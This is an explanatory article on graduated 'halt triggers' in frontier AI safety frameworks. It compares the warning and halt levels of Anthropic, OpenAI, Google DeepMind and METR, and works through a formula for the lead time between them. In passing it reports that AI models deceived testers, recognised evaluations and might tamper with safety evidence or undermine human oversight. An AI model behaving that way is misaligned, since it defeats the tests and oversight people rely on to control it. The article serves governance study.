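# Graduated Triggers for Halting Frontier AI Development

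## What is a graduated halt trigger, and why was one wanted?

A graduated halt trigger is a plan for slowing or stopping the development of artificial intelligence in steps. Its designers set a series of increasingly severe conditions in advance and attach an action to each, from closer testing to stronger protections to a halt. Such plans concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, built by a few companies. Interest in them grew in 2025 and 2026, as those companies' models came up to levels that the companies' own safety policies had marked as dangerous.

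Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a clear example. One threshold in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones, in the extreme without human involvement. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, by the newsletter writer Zinner (2026), one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year, with automated research plausibly behind a substantial part of the gain. In August 2026 the company estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. On 2 November it warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later it told them that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what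 it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had meanwhile spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central estimate that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

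The pace surprised people who follow the subject professionally. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), took the findings to show that the threshold had already been crossed and to suggest much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the surprise was misplaced, but confirmed that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until after it happened.

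### The six parts of a rung

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires someone to take a specified action once it is met. A graduated trigger, or ladder, is a series of triggers ordered by severity, each called a rung. Rungs that call for testing, notice or preparation are warning levels, and those at which training, internal use or release must stop are halt levels. Many rungs are based on a capability threshold, a specified level of model ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

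A fully specified rung has six parts. The right-hand column of the table below gives them for Anthropic's automated-research threshold, based on Zinner's account of the policy and the prospectus.

| Part | Meaning | Anthropic's automated-research rung |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What someone measures or watches | The pace at which Anthropic's models improve |
| Threshold | The value at which the rung applies | Double the baseline pace, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the gain |
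| Remedy | What the developer must then do | Record critical development activity, pursue security research, test models systematically for unwanted aims, report on progress |
| Decider | Who rules that the rung applies and, later, that the remedy suffices | Anthropic |
| Clock | How soon the remedy must be in place, and how long work may go on without it | On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports |
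| Exit condition | What must hold before stopped work resumes, or before the developer goes past the rung | These remedies run alongside continued development, so there is no stop to lift |

METR describes this threshold as an early warning, which explains the empty last row. The measured factor was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic had crossed the line at 2 depended on who ruled and what they accepted as evidence. Zinner reports that, by METR's arithmetic, the unpublished figures behind the August report implied 1.97. Anthropic's rule allows it to count expectations, with good reason, because the research that produced faster progress is over by the time benchmark scores reveal it, but outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen.

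The decider often has a second ruling to make. Most company policies let work continue past a threshold if the protections are good enough, and deciding whether they are is a safeguard-sufficiency judgment. The clock matters because without a deadline, a developer can spend as long as it likes preparing a remedy. A dwell limit prevents this by setting the longest time a developer may remain at a rung without meeting its conditions. A default-to-pause rule also prevents it, by stopping work unless someone with authority approves its continuing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, included an exit condition in the limits he proposed for the industry in November 2026. He wants a standard to name a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

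### What a halt can stop

A developer trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its numerical settings, called weights. This continues first until the model predicts text well (pretraining), and then until it does well on tasks that earn it a reward (reinforcement learning). Internal use begins when the company's staff start using the model, often long before customers hear of it. Release is when people outside the company get access, through an app or a paid programming interface or, for some models, by downloading the weights.

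Anthropic's acceleration came from the middle stage. The Indian Express reports that the models behind it were unreleased, that they finished training between July and October 2026, and that staff using the strongest of them rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, as METR itself warns. But if the effect is even partly real, a rule that blocks only release would not affect it, because the research would continue internally with the better model.

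Halts also differ in how they end. A pause interrupts work already under way, with the intention of resuming it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A delay postpones work that has not begun, as when Anthropic put back pretraining of its next model from November to January. A permanent stop ends the work for good, but it may apply only to a release while development continues. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in its predecessor, but it hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, as Zvi noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

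Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for this in September 2026, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* stresses that he was not calling for a moratorium.

### How a developer knows it has reached a rung

The usual test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best out of it. This may be far more than it does for an ordinary user, so testers supply tools, better instructions and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scoring its answers on a public set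 of biology questions. A strong result shows that a capability exists, but a weak one may only mean that the testers missed it. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Pachocki expects that to get worse.

A time horizon summarizes many such tests as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Testers time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve of its success rate against the human times. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes the chosen rate, commonly 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may take only minutes. This measure suits a ladder because designers can place successive rungs at, say, a day, a week and a month.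 It works only while the test set contains enough long tasks to tell strong models apart.

### From if-then commitments to ladders

Companies began adopting rules of this kind in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a primer on the idea by METR. The rules are if-then commitments, under which a developer must have certain protections in place, or else hold back, if a model shows a dangerous capability. This let companies make promises about risks that did not yet exist without stopping work in the meantime.

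Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR compared them. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, but only six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

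The Frontier Model Forum finds that these frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm without added safeguards. The second determines whether, with safeguards added, the developer may continue training or deploy the model. A halt is therefore triggered by inadequate safeguards, never by capability alone.

Scientists who speak of "red lines" usually want something stricter than an if-then threshold, which a developer can pass by adding better safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a red line in terms of model capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigations. The sources they cite for this definition include a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They caution that no definition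 of the term is universally accepted.

A survey that 166 experts answered in the autumn of 2024 helps explain the interest in graduated triggers. Respondents generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as prompting further scrutiny, requiring more protection or pausing development, but they were uncertain how many tiers there should be. Most wanted a company that breached a threshold to disclose it, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. Lawmakers also left that question largely open. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds, which may have several tiers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

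### Three responses to an early trigger

When a model meets a halt condition sooner than planned, the developer can halt, rewrite the condition, or split it into levels.

The argument for obeying a threshold is that it has no other use. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* after two near misses that spring. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills and that revisions within months might reach the critical level. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections against theft and misuse. Both companies released their models. Newman and colleagues concluded that a response plan has to include refusing a release, and that the company concerned should not be the only judge of when. The argument against obeying is that a company that stops alone is at a disadvantage to its competitors.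 OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it asked for common standards, A News reports. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

There is also a respectable argument for rewriting thresholds. The people who wrote the first ones were guessing about systems that did not yet exist, and some of their guesses were bound to be poor. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision, so a company that changes a threshold need not break its word. But a developer learns most about where a threshold should be just as its model reaches it, which is also when moving the threshold saves it the most money. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

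Splitting a single limit into levels seems to avoid that choice. Pachocki's proposal begins with one limit and anticipates later ones. OpenAI's leaders followed it on 30 November 2026 with a call for industry-wide limits that could change as safeguards improve. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A company gives up less by taking a smaller first step, so it is more likely to take it, and rivals are more likely to match it. Levels also give a developer options between carrying on as before and shutting down, which matters when the evidence is as uncertain as an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But more levels also require more judgments. For example, after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports, someone still had to decide what that level required.

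### Two expectations about the last rung

Supporters of graduated steps expect the early ones to make a full halt possible. A full halt needs measurements that rivals accept, inspectors who know the systems, security good enough to prevent theft of the idle model, and people who have stopped a large training run before, all of which must be developed in advance. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, comes close to this view. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to "hit the brakes later when it counts". He defends a slower pace rather than any particular sequence of steps, and since he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers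 build as fast as they can, the early step he has in mind is already a demanding one.

METR's work at Anthropic is a modest example of the outside assessment such a halt would draw on. Its researchers saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but the practice still has far to go. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them on the ground that the details would help others develop AI faster.

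Graduated steps may instead make a halt less likely, because each step taken becomes a reason not to take the final one. A developer that added monitoring at one step and held back a release at the next can point to both when a halt is due and argue that its precautions are working. By then, more customers and investors depend on its models, and the further risk looks small compared with the risk already accepted. The Frontier Model Forum recognises a related problem, "risk creep", in which a developer that counts only the risk its model adds to what is already available may let the total risk rise gradually.

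Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes an angry version of the complaint about Anthropic's postponed training run. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, that the company alone decides when the security and alignment work is finished, and that its commercial models kept arriving on schedule. The blogger grants that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post criticizes one delay at one company, not graduated triggers in general, but its objection applies equally to any trigger level where the developer both makes the decision and writes the condition for ending the halt.

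## How does a warning level differ from a halt level?

A warning level gives a developer time to prepare before its models reach the halt level. The two levels also need different standards of evidence. A false alarm at a warning level leads to some extra testing, so a developer can treat the level as reached unless it can show otherwise. A false alarm at a halt level leaves an expensive training run idle, so a developer will want much better evidence before accepting that the level has been reached. Google DeepMind, a pair of Chinese organisations and METR have each published a different design for handling this difference. A short formula gives a first estimate of how far apart the levels must be.

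### Google's early-warning evaluations

Thorough testing takes time, so developers do it at intervals, and a model can become dangerous between tests. Google DeepMind designed its Frontier Safety Framework with that gap in mind. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency gains) and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It also promised early-warning evaluations, which a model should pass some way before it becomes dangerous, so that the next round of testing would not come too late.

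The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level for each of the main ways a model could cause severe harm. The level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause harm in that way. For cyberattacks, a model reaches it by helping attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Before the first release of a new frontier model, Google runs early-warning evaluations, using tools and extra computing power to bring out what the model can do. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which should flag that a model could reach the critical level before Google next assesses it.

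Reaching the alert threshold does not halt development. Google's staff, with outside experts where needed, judge how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans add protections. If the staff judge that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead raise the alert threshold. That is sensible when the original threshold was too low, but it also lets a developer clear a warning without changing the model.

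The critical level is not strictly a halt level, because Google can go past it once it judges its protections sufficient. For misuse risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, the check on deployment protections covers only release to outsiders, not internal use or further training. Further training also requires that the weights be secure enough against theft, but Google may accept less security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models.

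Google's critical level for accelerated AI research depends on early warning more than the others do, because it is reached only after people have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically. Only the alert threshold can give notice before that happens. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work.

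The April version also added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth when Google cannot rule out that its understanding of its own situation and its ability to get around basic oversight would let it significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

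### What followed the Gemini alerts

When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in spring 2025, Google's rules still allowed its release because an alert calls for a response plan, not a delay. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that the newer model had stronger cyber skills than its predecessor and that Google had not found that it reached the critical level.

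About ten months after the first alert, the critical level was still ahead, though Google had thought it might be only months away. The alert may simply have come early, which is a small fault in an alert. But Google's critical level depends on a judgment about expected harm and has no numerical threshold, so a company that judges its own models could keep finding that they fall just short. Outsiders have little way of telling which happened.

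Google's wording grew more serious with its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out" that the model, without protections, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Google added protections and released the model in stages. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google limited it to trusted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026 because of its cybersecurity skills, while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to the company's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

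The warning therefore changed, for thirteen days, who could use the model, and presumably changed the protections for longer. Zvi thinks the practical decisions of the three leading American companies have seemed reasonable so far, but he observes that the companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the overall picture. He thinks this works in a company that keeps to the spirit of its rules and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe.

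### Yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built their framework around two lines. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator and a red line is an intolerable threshold. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. In the green zone, a developer can deploy its model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it has to strengthen its protections and control deployment. In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both.

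This scheme is easier to follow than Google's because a model's zone also determines what kind of action to take. The red zone calls for suspension, whereas Google's critical level calls for a further judgment about safeguards. But the words "development and/or deployment" let a developer choose which to suspend, so it could withdraw a model from customers, continue training its successor, and still claim to have respected the red line.

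The laboratory applied the scheme to recent frontier models in July 2025. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, studied seven areas of risk and found no model past a red line. The results differed a good deal below that:

| Risk area | Where the models stood in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None past the yellow line |
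| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |

On biology and chemistry, Chen and colleagues could not say that most models were below the yellow line, and saying more would have required detailed work on how an attacker would proceed. Their clean result on cyberattacks came within months of Google's alert about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two findings need not conflict, since each organisation chose its own tests and drew its own line, so a reader who knew only that a model had or had not reached "the warning level" for cyberattacks would learn little.

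Most models are in the yellow zone for persuasion, so most developers ought to be strengthening protections and controlling deployment, but a laboratory that tests other companies' models cannot make them do so. The zones it assigns are grades, and they become triggers only when a developer or regulator binds itself to act on them.

Timing also matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer control deployment, which is the remedy for the yellow zone. Warnings for these models therefore have to come, and preparation has to finish, before release. Concordia AI has since worked with the Chinese developer Z.AI on a framework for such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

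### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy, with blanks to fill in, for companies whose models still trail the leaders. It begins with tests that take little effort. A model counts as safe to develop and deploy, with respect to catastrophic risk, if it meets three conditions. It must score below a chosen value on every general benchmark on a list. It must also score below what METR calls pre-hazard thresholds on benchmarks for weapons, cyberattack and AI research. Finally, the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

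METR's template leaves the cut-offs blank but gives scores for comparison. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its GPT-4o 57.4%. The template puts pre-hazard thresholds significantly below both the experts and the reference models, so a company following it would choose a figure well under 57%. That margin gives less warning than it seems to, because the gap between OpenAI's models and the experts shrank from about 22 points to 6 in the roughly four months between the two models' releases in 2024.

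When a model fails any of the three conditions, the responsible team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the staff, and a stricter regime begins immediately. The company must then identify tasks a model would have to master before it could be dangerous, and show that its model cannot do them. Testers have to try as hard to get the model to do these tasks as a malicious user with full access to the weights might, including by retraining it, connecting it to tools and running several copies together. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the report and make the final decision on which capabilities the company can rule out.

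Before training its leading model further, the company also writes a safety case, which a third party must approve. The safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a hazardous level without the necessary protections. The whole evaluation repeats for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months, because developers can improve a model considerably after its main training run.

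The halt has three forms. First, the company stops development at the limit set by the approved safety case. The stop also covers other models of comparable or greater capability, so the company cannot carry on with a sister model. Second, the company does not deploy a model until it has confirmed that its own security matches the model's capabilities. Third, if it cannot confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it halts frontier development until it can.

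METR's warning level therefore leads towards a halt unless someone produces evidence against it. Google's strictest conditions apply only after its staff conclude that a model has reached a critical level, while a company using METR's template must act unless it can make a reasonably strong case that the model has not reached one. The drawback is that a company could have to stop because its tests were poor rather than because its model was dangerous. METR cautions that the later stages may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models.

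The template also asks companies to publish two kinds of score for each hazard. The first is a score below which they are confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is their best estimate of how a model with the capability would perform. The gap between these scores gives a company room to prepare. METR (2025), a later template, includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers, which expresses that gap as time.

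### The lead time between two levels

Suppose that capability, on a scale such as the time horizon, doubles every d days. After t days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). If the halt level is R times the warning level, a model that has just reached the warning level arrives at the halt level when 2^(t/d) equals R. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives the lead time:

lead time = d × log₂(R)

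METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the halt level is four times the warning level, capability has to double twice, so the lead time between them is 178 days. At a doubling time of 207 days, close to the roughly seven months METR measured since 2019, the same spacing gives 414 days. A developer that spaced its levels for the slower pace would have less than half the lead time it expected if capability grew at the faster one.

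Neither figure is time that a developer can actually use. A model may pass the warning level the day after a test, and nobody will know until the next one, so the gap between tests, G, comes off in full. Tests can also understate what a model can do. If the true capability is E times the measured one, the model is already part of the way to the halt level when the warning sounds, and the loss is d × log₂(E) days. What remains is:

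usable lead time = d × log₂(R/E) − G

If the halt level is four times the warning level, capability doubles every 89 days, and tests run every three months (91 days), a developer could have as few as 87 days between detecting the warning level and reaching the halt level. If the tests also understate capability by a factor of 1.5, that falls to 35 days. With tests every six months, the minimum frequency in METR's template, the margin is slightly below zero even if the tests are perfect, so the model could pass both levels between one test and the next. The template also requires a retest when effective compute quadruples, which would often bring the test forward but gives little protection against improvements made after the main training run.

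To find the spacing that a given preparation time requires, the formula can run in reverse:

R = E × 2^((L + G)/d)

Here L is the preparation time wanted. A company might need roughly 180 days to improve its security or arrange outside testing, and the required spacing for that L is as follows.

| Doubling time | Perfect, continuous testing | Test every 3 months | Every 3 months, capability understated 1.5 times | Every 6 months, capability understated 1.5 times |
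|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 25.1 |
| 207 days | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

On a time-horizon ladder, the warning level can be calculated from the halt level. If training must stop when models can do a month of skilled work (about 167 hours), and tests run every three months with the error above, the warning level has to be about 45 hours on the slower trend and about 13 hours on the faster one. The easiest improvement is to test more often. At a doubling time of 89 days, testing every three months instead of every six halves the necessary ratio between the two levels, so a developer can set a higher warning level that will cause fewer false alarms.

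### Why the spacing remains a guess

The formula depends on the doubling time, which is estimated from past models and can change before the halt level is reached. A developer that chose a spacing of 3.7 assuming a doubling time of 207 days would have about 25 days of preparation instead of 180 if the true figure were 89. Faster AI research would also shorten the lead time. If time horizons grew 1.9 times as fast, the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic's benchmark scores, a lead time of 178 days would shrink to 94.

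The doubling time also depends on what testers measure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months in tests up to 2025. At that rate, models would take 16 months to move between levels a factor of four apart, nearly three times the lead time on METR's faster trend. General software skill may be a poor guide to how soon a model becomes dangerous in biology or cyberattack, and a set of levels covering several risks may need different spacing for each.

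Test sets also run out of long tasks, so testers cannot place a model between two levels or update the trend. Testing error is hard to estimate because it includes any ability a model doesn't show when it recognises a test. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon showed much higher awareness of evaluations than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results.

Companies train models in generations, so capability rises in steps, and a single new model may pass both the warning level and the halt level. Google does its main assessment before a new model's first external release, but by then staff may have been using the model internally for weeks or months.

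Finally, many levels have no scale at all. No one can say what four times Google's cyber alert threshold would be, since both the alert and the critical level draw on expert judgment. The spacing between them can only be worked out afterwards. About 550 days passed between the first Gemini cyber alert and Argon's general release, and Google has still not declared the critical level reached. If Google is right, the critical level was at least five times the alert threshold on the AI Security Institute's eight-month trend, and more than seventy times on METR's 89-day trend. Five times would be an ordinary spacing, but seventy times would mean either that Google had set its alert so early that it gave almost no information about when to act, or that the critical level had moved up as the models approached it.

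## What do company safety frameworks require at each rung?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cover the risk of AI speeding up AI research, which makes it useful for comparing their frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic put numbers on their critical levels for this risk, but Google does not. The risk is hard to cover with a halt rule because the danger arises inside the company, when staff use one model to build the next.

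Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July, and Google's framework dates from April. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, when the company dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings to concentrate on High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November OpenAI was still rating new models High or Critical in the same three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

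The three companies' rungs for AI research compare as follows.

| Rung | Measure | Required action | Decider | Time limit | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whether a model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Secure the model against theft | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | None | Security that meets the High standard |
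| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or new model generations in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt further development | Leadership, advised by the same group | None | Critical-level safeguards, which OpenAI must first specify |
| Anthropic, automated research | A model that could replace all research staff, or a doubled pace of progress, observed or expected | Safety projects and public reports; delay in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports every 3–6 months; none for the projects | After a delay, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead |
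| Google, alert threshold | Early-warning tests | Write a response plan | Google staff, with outside experts where needed | None | Work does not stop |
| Google, critical level | Progress substantially faster than in the past, after people used the model to speed it up | Make a safety case; secure the weights | An internal governance body | None | Approval of the safety case |

### What each top rung stops

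OpenAI's top rung, Critical, is the closest to a conventional halt. When a model under development reaches it, the company will "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it wrote this, as the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, so it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

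OpenAI's halt covers training, which many company rules do not, but the company can end it by writing the missing standard and meeting it. It has already gone through this process for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* set out the safeguards OpenAI thought Critical cyber capabilities required, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, is rated Critical in that category. A Critical rating therefore does not rule out training or release. None of OpenAI's released models has reached Critical for self-improvement, so the company has not yet applied the rule there. A separate clause lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protections.

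Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to stop. For each threshold, its policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take and, separately, those it recommends to the whole industry. Past the automated-research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no outsider could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind this argument, so reviewers should consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic itself plans to work on these problems and report publicly on that work, but it does not promise to make the argument.

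As the thresholds become more serious, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry get stricter but its own commitments get looser, whereas a ladder would normally demand more of a company at each rung. For models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the industry. For models that could replace a leading specialist in designing a new weapon, it recommends that the industry be able to resist well-funded teams, but promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses. For automated research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

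Anthropic's only duties to delay are in an appendix about competitors. The first applies if it has built, or will imminently build, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". This duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's fall short of theirs. Outside those cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints about the company appears in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes this as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic says that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

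The wording also makes it unclear what follows from Anthropic's 10 November announcement that it had met the threshold. The duties to delay depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that the day before the announcement, the company's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that it did not consider that model to have done so, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic has therefore announced that it met the threshold without naming a model that crossed it. The first duty to delay could still apply, since it covers imminent models, but it would also require Anthropic to have clear evidence about competitors whose internal models it cannot see.

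Google's framework has no comparable instruction to stop at its top rung, since the company can go past a critical level once it judges its protections sufficient. In its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case reviews beyond release to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical levels for AI research. Its rule for this risk is therefore broader than its rule for weapons or cyberattacks.

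Meta was blunter, writing in the framework METR compared in December 2025 that if a model reaches the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development". But Meta's thresholds covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They also depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not meet them. xAI relied on numerical benchmarks, which are easier for outsiders to check, but it described them only as measures it "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework but none for halting development.

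### Internal use

For this risk, the important requirements are those a company must meet before its own staff use a new model at scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages. Researchers first keep the model in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. Staff then use it under alignment tests and close monitoring, and finally outsiders get access. The model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. Google also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use.

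Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has already analysed publicly. Staff can use the model before the analysis is published, so outsiders may learn of it only after staff have relied on it for weeks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, still approves relevant deployment decisions before they take effect.

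The policy also does not prohibit Anthropic from using models for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but it requires risk reports to cover such models. In its prospectus, however, the company told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering updating the policy to preserve human control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

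California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, which could make a voluntary rung legally binding. However, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the document with legal force does not bind Anthropic on the use that matters most for this risk.

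### Deadlines and deciders

None of the three companies sets a dwell limit, whereas METR's template for less advanced developers would have a company halt frontier work after four weeks if it could not confirm that its security was adequate. The only period in OpenAI's rule favours the developer, because the acceleration must last several months before the Critical level applies.

Anthropic comes closest to a schedule. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets target dates for safety goals. One goal is a method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections) that outperforms every outside tester in its rewards programme. Anthropic also promises this project at the automated-research threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a target of 1 January 2027 and completion on 6 October 2026, five weeks before the company announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic therefore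 finished part of the promised response before the trigger fired, as an early warning is meant to allow. But the company describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and missing a date does not stop any work.

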